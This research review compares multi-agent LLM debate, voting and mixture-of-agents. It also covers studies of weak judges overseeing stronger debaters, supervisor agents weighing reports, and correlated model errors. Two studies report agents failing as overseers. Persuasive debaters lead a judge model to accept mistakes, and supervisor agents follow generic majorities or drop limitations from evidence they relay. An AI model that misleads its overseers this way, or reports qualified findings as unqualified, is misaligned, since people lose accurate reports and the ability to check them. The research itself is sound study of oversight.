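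Bertalanič and Fortuna note that Qwen's agents recovered wrong answers at a higher rate than they lost right ones, and conclude that the final vote lost the gain. A simpler explanation is that the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. The break-even formula for supervisors also applies here. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's recoveries and losses balance at an accuracy of 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or 59%, and the average Qwen agent was right 59.9% of the time after the last round. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the balance point is 13%, and the average agent ended at 14.4%. In these two cases, the agents' accuracy ended about as high as their rates of losing and recovering answers would allow.

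Another control suggests that the content of the peers' messages did little to improve accuracy. When Qwen's agents received reasoning about unrelated problems instead, they scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, better than with relevant reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar control on exam questions, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0% with messages about other questions and 56.7% with real debate. Unrelated reasoning can still contain useful methods or a helpful layout, so these controls don't remove everything useful from the messages.

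Agents improved by revising alone, which seems to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues that models correct their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback. A single Qwen agent solved only 25.6% of GSM-Hard problems, while ten agents revising alone solved 61.0%. But the first prompt limited solutions to four lines, and the revision prompt dropped that limit. After one revision, the share of problems that at least one of the ten agents solved rose from 39.7% to 70.0%, so many agents were probably working through the problem properly for the first time. A single agent that was prompted to work carefully and given a larger token allowance solved 43.5% of GSM-Hard problems. On MMLU-Hard, it matched the ten revising agents at 66.7% with a tenth of their tokens.

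So this experiment is weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes, but better evidence that a vote among several fuller attempts can replace a debate.

### Budgets at which multi-agent methods win

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues make the best case for the other side in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They argue that earlier comparisons, including the one by Huang and colleagues, tested debate with a fixed number of agents and rounds, which may not be the best way to use a given compute budget. They therefore tested 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro), using Llama 3.1 70B.

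The fourth method, mixture-of-agents, arranges agents in layers. Agents in the first layer answer separately. Agents in each later layer read all the answers from the previous layer and write improved ones, and a final agent combines the results. Unlike debaters, these agents don't receive the whole earlier discussion.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3 |
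| Majority vote (self-consistency) | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4 |

The largest budget was about 20 times the cost of one answer. The vote stopped improving at around ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving. A single agent that repeatedly refined its own answer did worse than one that answered once, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend the vote for budgets up to three times the cost of one answer. Mixture-of-agents achieves most of its eventual gain at about five times the cost of one answer.

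Debate leads the vote by only 1.3 points, and each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. Picking the best of several configurations on the same questions also inflates every method's accuracy, particularly for methods with more settings to vary. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the methods rank in the same order under similar configurations.

It also matters that they measure computation by estimated time. Reading takes a model much less time than writing, because it can process a whole prompt at once but has to produce its output one token at a time. Most of what debate adds is reading, so debate looks worse in a comparison by total tokens than in one by time. Both comparisons are valid. A builder who runs models on their own hardware may care about time, while one who pays a provider would need to compare the prices of input and output tokens.

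Model size could be another reason for the disagreement. On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a two-layer mixture-of-agents with Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.2 points below voting at an equal token cost. An agent that combines several answers needs to judge which parts are right, and the 70-billion-parameter model may be better at this. The two experiments also differ in budget and layout, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

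### Mixing different models

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls for teams that combine different models. The paper offers little support for ordinary debate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, debate methods beat the sampled baseline in only 19% of the comparisons taken from that paper, though those comparisons did not match budgets.

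A vote can also combine different models, so if a mixed team is more accurate, debate isn't necessarily the reason. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with two teams, each with five agents from one model and five from another.

| Team and questions | Mixed, revising alone (%) | Mixed, debate (%) | Best single-model debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 35.0 | 33.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 51.7 | 48.3 | 60.7 |
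| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 50.0 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 54.5 | 48.0 | 62.0 |

Only the third row supports mixing models. Debate between Llama and Ministral scored more than 20 points higher than either model debating copies of itself, and 12 points higher than the same mixed team revising alone. In the other three rows, the mixed team did worse with debate than without it, and worse than its better member debating copies of itself. The experiment used 100 questions per set and a single run, so the third-row result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

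Adding weaker models can also lower the score. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a mixture-of-agents with three 70-billion-parameter models in two layers scored 70.1%. A larger version with four layers and two additional 8-billion-parameter models scored 67.5%.

A cheaper option is to give copies of one model different roles. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist to Qwen agents answering medical questions, and debate scored 84.2% against 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, where the roles included mathematician and lawyer, debate scored 80% against 94% for a vote.

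### Factual accuracy

Debate might help more with facts than with reasoning. If separate drafts contain different invented details, comparing the drafts may expose them, but it won't help if every copy of a model has learned the same false fact.

Debate shows no consistent advantage over a vote on multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge. In tests by Choi and colleagues, two rounds of debate with Qwen beat the vote by 1 point on medicine and 3 on common sense, but with Llama they trailed it by 3 and 5. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a vote among nine answers did at least as well as debate on both exam and common-sense questions.

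A plain vote doesn't work for longer texts such as biographies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a fairer baseline, in which several agents write drafts separately and one more call reads them all and writes the final text, using as many tokens in total as the debate. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether an improvement in Du and colleagues' biographies comes from the debate or from having several drafts to choose from.

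Choi and colleagues tested debate on summaries of 30 news articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference summary. The single-word score was 27.6 for the best single agent and 28.3 after three rounds of debate, and the score for longer sequences barely changed. These scores are weak evidence about hallucination, since a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a name or a date wrong.

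Debate can help agents that look things up in a way it couldn't help any of these teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer. They can only help the agents make better use of what they have. But if each agent searches and finds a different document, debate lets them combine the evidence, which a vote on their separate answers may never do.

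His experiment with divided evidence shows how badly small models can do that job. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other criteria, which favoured the right one.

| Method | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2 |
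| Random choice | 25.0 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 |

Debate clearly beat a vote that used almost the same number of tokens, but both did worse than guessing. All the agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases, so the team usually lacked the full evidence. The single agent with everything in its prompt used about 800 tokens, while the debate used more than 23,000. When the documents fit into one agent's context, builders should probably try putting them there before dividing them among debaters.

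Looking up facts can also help verify answers, as the database of chemistry facts did, but that benefit doesn't require a second agent. A fair test would give the same database to the debating team and the single agent.

### Do the results carry over to current models?

Most of the evidence against debate comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer without extended reasoning. Such models often lose track of long prompts, and debate lengthens prompts. Current models handle long texts much better and usually reason at length before they answer, so the drop in accuracy on the arithmetic tests, for example, is a poor guide to how debate would affect them.

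Results for larger models are mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5-32B, and no agent abandoned a right answer in the last round of debate. The team still scored 58.6%, against 63.0% for revising alone, because nearly all of its agents had settled on the same answers and stopped changing them. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better with debate than with a vote, but they didn't test any reasoning models.

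In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, multi-agent systems scored lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines without communication, by an average of 5.3 points with ordinary models and 2.8 points with reasoning models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran one small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, through their protocol. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0% and a vote on the first answers scored 73.0%. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0%, compared with 86.0% for the vote and 87.0% for revising alone. The agents changed only 2–6% of their answers in each round, but on MMLU-Hard most of the changes that affected correctness turned wrong answers into right ones, as debate is meant to do. Debate's lead over the vote on MMLU-Hard was four questions out of 100, and it used almost 15 times as many tokens as a single agent, which scored 85.0%.

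## How well does a judge or supervisor weigh what other agents say?

A judge or supervisor is meant to assess what other agents say, rather than count their arguments or trust the most confident one. Researchers have tested how well they do this in two settings. In the first, a judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the second, a supervisor combines reports from several agents into one decision or document.

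### Judges who can't see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo had the whole story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either a model or a person, saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly.

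Other judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser also had the story but had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

| What the judge had | Model as judge (%) | Person as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Two debaters | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 92.5 | Not tested |

People who judged debates also knew fairly well when to trust their own judgment. Keeping only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Judges' mistakes usually happened because the debater with the right answer argued weakly and picked poor quotes.

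Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when it heard debaters but less accurate when it heard an adviser, probably because an adviser who argues well for a wrong answer has no opponent to quote the passage that refutes it.

Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial handicap, though. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks where only the debaters could read an article with tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics, logic and exam questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones from that period.

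When the article was hidden from the judge, every model except the weakest, Gemma 7B, judged better after a debate than alone. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat a single adviser, but its advantage over an unaided judge mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

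Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that beating an adviser who is wrong half the time is not very impressive, so they also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right for 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges agreed with the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, where the adviser was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

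### Why it matters what the debaters know

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give a formula for what a judge can gain from a debate. In a slightly simplified form, for a question whose answer is yes or no, it is

log-odds after = log-odds before + *l*(*A*) + *l*(*B*)

Here *l*(*A*) is the logarithm of how many times more likely debater *A*'s message would be if the answer were yes than if it were no, given everything the judge has already seen. *l*(*B*) is the same quantity for debater *B*.

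Suppose a judge thinks a yes is 60% likely, or odds of 3 to 2. One debater then produces a verified quote that is four times more likely to exist if the answer is yes than if it is no. The odds become 12 to 2, or about 86%. If the debater instead gave a speech it could have made equally convincing for either answer, the odds would stay at 3 to 2.

When the judge can't see the story, debaters have many chances to provide evidence they can't fabricate, because a verified quote must appear in the text. If the judge has already read the story, quotes add no new information, so debate can help only by pointing out something the judge overlooked. The same is true in a team whose members all hold the same evidence.

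Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee this benefit. If debaters are rewarded only for winning, they may settle into making arguments that give the judge no information about which answer is true, and the judge then does no better than it would alone. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that the debates in the two 2024 studies were informative. They also rank collaborative debate first in theory, consensus-seeking debate second and competitive debate last. But the ranking compares the worst possible outcome of competitive debate with the best possible outcomes of the other two, so it is weak evidence of which works best in practice.

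Their experiments are more informative. Two models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4, which both could see in full, contained a mistake. In competitive debate, one argued that it did and the other that it didn't. In consensus-seeking debate, they tried to agree. In collaborative debate, they were prompted to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checked their quotes, and the system skipped the debate if the models agreed from the start.

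The table shows average F2 scores out of 100, which penalise missed mistakes more than false alarms. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge in protocols that had one.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Vote | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
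| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

GPT-4o-mini judged much worse after competitive debate. Alone, it found most of the mistakes, but after hearing DeepSeek-R1 argue the other side, it accepted most of them. Debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. With the same two models as debaters (the first two rows), competitive debate scored 24 points higher when Llama was the judge, so much of the problem was how easily the debaters persuaded GPT-4o-mini.

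Collaborative debate avoided that damage, but its advantage over a single model was modest. It beat the better model in four of the six pairs tested. Over ten runs, the gains were 2.6 and 2.1 points for the two models of similar ability, GPT-4o-mini and Llama. It also beat self-consistency that used about the same number of tokens. Most of these models are from 2024, and current judges may be harder to fool.

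### A critic who may agree

In the competitive debates, one debater always had to defend a false claim. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One agent solves a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and defends its solution. A critic, using the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct.

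The table shows the change in macro-F1 relative to a judge that hears only the solver's defence. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
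| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but that was still a clear improvement. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input itself. The judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more of the right ones.

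In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also checked much less after hearing from a critic, and tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. These problems occurred together, so five pairs can't show whether fixing only one would be enough. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis for the same reason.

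A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further argument added no measurable improvement. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that three turns were no better than one. Builders using a critic this way could therefore save money by limiting it to one critique, but they would first need to check that the critic judges solutions better than the judge does alone.

### People as judges

Researchers often use models in place of people in these experiments, but models and people may respond differently to a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus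 4.5, and chose again.

Debate clearly helped people choose the true statement. The share who did so rose from 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. As in the story experiment, the debaters knew far more about the subject than the judges, but no program verified their quotes. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. That may be one reason these judges fell so far short of 88%.

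Models that judged the same kind of debate gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Models started with more right answers than people did, so they had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. In panels of similar models, a lone dissenting judge switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than from wrong to right. In diverse panels, lone dissenters more often switched from wrong to right.

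### Supervisors who combine reports

A supervisor usually has more to do than choose between two answers. It may receive several reports of uneven quality, and whoever reads its summary may never see them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this in three real institutions whose rules tell a senior person how to treat other people's material:

- A chair at the machine-learning conference ICLR has to weigh the reviewers' arguments and not just count them. Agents read a real paper, the authors' reply and four reviews written by a model. Three generic reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it.
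- A judge at the US Supreme Court has to verify what lawyers say. The researchers put a false procedural fact, such as what the lower court had decided, into one side's argument and left the official record correct.
- The chair of a UK parliamentary committee has to relay evidence along with its limitations. The researchers rewrote one claim from each of two witnesses so that it had two limitations, such as a small sample and a restricted time period.

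Eight models played these roles in 12,392 episodes. One prompt gave them only their role and task, and another also listed their duties. The table shows each model's failure rate, in percent, without and with the list of duties.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Repeated the false fact | Dropped both limitations from a cited claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 → 19 | 2 → 1 | 20 → 20 |
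| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 → 25 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47 → 30 | 1 → 0 | 44 → 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 → 36 | 3 → 0 | 45 → 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71 → 33 | 5 → 6 | 57 → 34 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43 → 23 | 7 → 7 | 65 → 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66 → 27 | 4 → 4 | 60 → 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 → 29 | 2 → 3 | 48 → 29 |
| All | 48 → 28 | 3 → 3 | 47 → 33 |

Agents repeated the false fact in only 2.9% of rulings across both prompts. The true rate may be even lower, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 cases they checked. But the low rate doesn't show that the agents compared the lawyers' claims with the record. They could have remembered some of the court cases from training, as Xie and colleagues point out. The task also required them to begin by stating the lower court's decision, which directed them to the fact that the researchers had usually changed.

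Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. The list of duties raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the lawyer from 9% to 25%. If a supervisor avoids a worker's error without pointing it out, the error may still be in the worker's report when another agent reads it.

Limitations disappeared much more often. Agents typically opened every file in a case, so they had access to the limitations but still reported qualified findings as unqualified. The rate is uncertain because it depends on what counts as keeping a limitation. Three people labelled a sample of the reports, and their estimates of the share of cited claims that had lost both ranged from 14% to 85%. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often this happens.

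General capability predicted these results poorly. Claude Opus 5 ranked first of the eight models on a general capability ranking and had the highest average across the three duties, but GLM-5.3 ranked third and came last on the duties when the prompt didn't list them.

### How much did the majority matter?

An agent that agrees with three generic reviewers may have reached the same conclusion from the paper alone. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a control in which agents read the paper without any reviews or authors' reply. The table shows the percentage of final decisions that differed from the conference's.

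| Model | No duties listed: with reviews | No duties listed: paper only | Duties listed: with reviews | Duties listed: paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 35 | 25 | 43 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71 | 25 | 33 | 24 |
| All eight models | 48 | 31 | 28 | 34 |

Across all models, agents would have disagreed with the conference 31% of the time without the reviews, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 points. The majority seems to have had no net effect on Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 disagreed with the conference almost three times as often with the reviews as without them.

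Listing the duties removed this excess. GPT-5.6 Sol even disagreed with the conference less often when it saw the hostile majority (25%) than when it saw the paper alone (43%), so something else in the file must have moved it toward the conference's decision. The detailed reviewer argued for that decision, and the authors' reply may also have helped.

Removing every numerical score from the reviews hardly changed the results, so agents were responding to the reviews' arguments and not just their scores. When two detailed reviews disagreed with two generic ones, agents sided with the detailed pair more often than they would have from the paper alone, whichever side that pair took. But generic reviews could outweigh detailed ones when there were more of them. In a smaller test with four models, agents followed the generic side 28% of the time when it outnumbered the detailed side two to one,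 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

Following the majority in this experiment wasn't necessarily a mistake. In a small pilot, two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. Both found that the lone, detailed reviewer's individual points were accurate more often than a majority reviewer's. But one specialist thought the majority's side was better supported overall on all four papers, and the other thought so on three. The researchers conclude that the lone reviewer has not been shown to be right.

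### The cost of spelling out the duties

The list of duties made agents more reluctant to follow any majority, even a well-argued one. In a control version, three detailed reviews argued for the conference's decision and one generic review argued against it. The list lowered agreement with this majority from 99% to 91%, and to 83–84% for two of the GPT-5.6 models.

Listing the duties moved agents 20 points closer to the conference's decision when the majority disagreed with it, and 8 points further away when the majority agreed. At these rates, the list helps overall only if the majority disagrees with the conference more than about 29% of the time. Among 119 real papers with a three-to-one split, it disagreed 22% of the time. The comparison is rough because the constructed reviews differ from real ones, but it suggests that telling a supervisor to resist majorities could do slightly more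 harm than good where majorities are usually right.

Listing the duties had a more clearly positive effect on parliamentary reports. It also led agents to cite more of the altered claims, 55% instead of 46%, so the two sets of reports don't cover exactly the same evidence. But among the 723 claims that agents cited under both prompts, the share that lost both limitations fell from 46% to 33%.

A second supervisor added almost no protection. In the conference task, the chair's recommendation went to a program chair, another agent that read the same paper, reviews and reply before making the final decision. When given no list of duties, the program chair agreed with the chair in 933 of 944 cases that had a generic majority. When told to decide independently and override a chair who merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939, and one model accounted for more than half of the exceptions.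 High agreement doesn't prove deference, because two agents that read the same file may reach the same conclusion independently. Either way, a second approval step like this one requires another reading of the whole file and rarely changes the decision.

These experiments test only one step of supervision. The agents couldn't ask a reviewer for evidence or send a report back, and Xie and colleagues didn't compare them with agents that had the same material but no senior role. The failures may therefore have little to do with hierarchy and could affect any agent that summarises others' work.

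### A combining agent that beat the vote

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *ReviewerToo*. They used gpt-oss-120b to review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Reviewer agents had different priorities, such as theory, experiments or clarity, and some were deliberately harsh or lenient. Another agent then combined their reviews. The table shows how often each method matched the recorded decision to accept or reject.

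| Method | Matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single reviewer agent | 71.9 |
| Majority of the three strongest reviewer agents | 71.2 |
| Majority of all reviewer agents | 75.1 |
| Combining agent, three strongest reviewer agents | 74.8 |
| Combining agent, all reviewer agents | 81.8 |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9 |

A vote gives a reviewer who rejects nearly everything the same weight as a careful one, while a combining agent can discount the harsh reviewer's verdict and still use any real flaw it found. But unlike the vote, the combining agent also used a reply to the reviews, written by another agent in the role of the paper's author, and a fact-checking step that discarded reviewers' claims the paper didn't support. Without a control in which the agent sees only the paper, we can't tell how much of its 6.7-point lead over the vote came from weighing the reviews well.

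The choice of reviews also made a large difference. When the combining agent received reviews from the three strongest reviewers together with the paper's "base" configuration, it matched only 61.2% of outcomes. Individual reviewer agents got worse after reading the author agent's reply, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected.

The two studies are consistent, because a supervisor can do better than a vote on average and still follow a majority too readily when it is wrong. Sahu and colleagues' reviewers were mostly trying to assess the paper, so their majority was usually a useful guide, and the combining agent could improve on it by correcting some of its mistakes. Xie and colleagues set the majority against the conference's decision to see which one agents would follow.

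### What a historical decision can stand for

Both studies score agents against a conference's decisions. These decisions are useful because they were made before the experiment and don't depend on another model's opinion. Researchers can use them to test whether an agent predicts what an institution will do, or as a fixed reference for testing whether reviews push an agent one way or the other.

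The conference's decision to accept or reject a paper can't show whether the paper was good. Sahu and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a similar conference, in which acceptance decisions varied almost randomly. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing accepted papers with high scores and rejected papers with low ones, but they still call the outcome a reference direction, not a measure of quality. Sahu and colleagues included many borderline papers and counted 500 withdrawn papers as rejections, although authors can withdraw a paper for many reasons.

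The comparison with people is also partly circular. Human reviewers' scores help determine the conference's decision, so their 83.9% agreement with it overstates how well they would do against an independent standard.

The Supreme Court task avoids this difficulty because the lower court's decision is on record regardless of who won the case. Researchers could similarly test how well a chair weighs reviews by planting a serious flaw in a paper, having only one reviewer report it, and counting how often the chair acts on that report.

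## What happens when agents share a mistake or pass one on?

A team with five reviewers may not get five independent checks. If all five would overlook the same bug, they are no better than one reviewer at catching it. Other mistakes start with a single agent and spread to the rest through messages. The damage then depends on which agents read its work and whether they have another source to compare it with.

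### What a shared mistake costs a vote

Suppose three voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Now suppose that the three voters all give the same answer on half of the questions, and that this answer is still right 70% of the time. Voting doesn't improve accuracy on those questions, so overall accuracy is halfway between 70% and 78.4%, or 74.2%. If the voters always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter.

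Choi and colleagues' guarantee is a form of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the team grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the theorem's two conditions: each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters' errors must be independent. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters like them makes the result worse.

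Independence can fail even when voters never communicate, because some questions mislead most voters. Suppose four fifths of questions are ordinary and the rest are tricky, and each voter is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on tricky ones. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right 76% of the time, and as more voters are added, accuracy approaches only 80%, because the majority gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every tricky one wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

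*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that, with more than two possible answers, the accuracy limit for voting among repeated samples from one model is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Voting can therefore correct a model's occasional mistakes, but not a wrong answer that it gives more often than the right one.

The earlier formula for the value of similar responses, *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), also applies to voters, with *ρ* as the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight voters count as 2.6 independent ones, and at 0.1, a thousand count as about ten. These figures describe how much the share of votes varies from question to question, so they don't translate directly into accuracy.

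### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60 | 33 |
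| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 | 13 |

The last column assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Exam questions often include one meant to tempt people, so some of the excess may come from the questions rather than from something the models share. Whatever causes the overlap, a vote still returns the tempting answer.

More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

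similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. But these models are now old, and both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions.

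Later studies confirm that models' errors overlap. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 models approved or rejected claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Repeated judgments by one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them brought almost no benefit. Open models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

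Li and Hai also calculate the lowest error rate that a majority can reach, however many members it has:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

Here *p* is each member's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *ρ* is the correlation between the members' underlying leanings, not between their recorded errors. With *p* = 80% and *ρ* = 0.6, an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member.

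Asking one model three times brought only a tiny benefit, while self-consistency raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by more than four points in tests by Wunderlich and colleagues. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Errors in a long solution can lead to many different wrong answers, which split the vote, but when the only choices are to approve or reject, all the wrong votes are for the same option.

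Overlap can be even greater on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors could explain this, but so could the fact that a plain vote counts weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

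It is less clear how much independence a builder gains by choosing models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, baseline agreement on errors was about 40%. Agreement was 6.6 points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same architecture. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for capability and type of task. Neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors by different models in that study had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates counted as only 1.65 independent ones. Comparing candidates' errors on the team's own kind of work is therefore a better way to find independent reviewers than choosing models from different companies.

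### A supervisor built on its workers' model

A supervisor that checks a worker by solving the problem itself and comparing answers will miss an error whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose it gets half of the worker's failed questions wrong and, when it does, gives the worker's wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. It then misses 30% of the worker's errors. A copy of the worker might get 90% of those questions wrong and match the worker's wrong answer on 90% of them, and so miss 81%. The percentages other than the 60% are invented, but they show how a supervisor can be as accurate as its workers overall and still catch few of their mistakes.

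This problem also arises when models grade other models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

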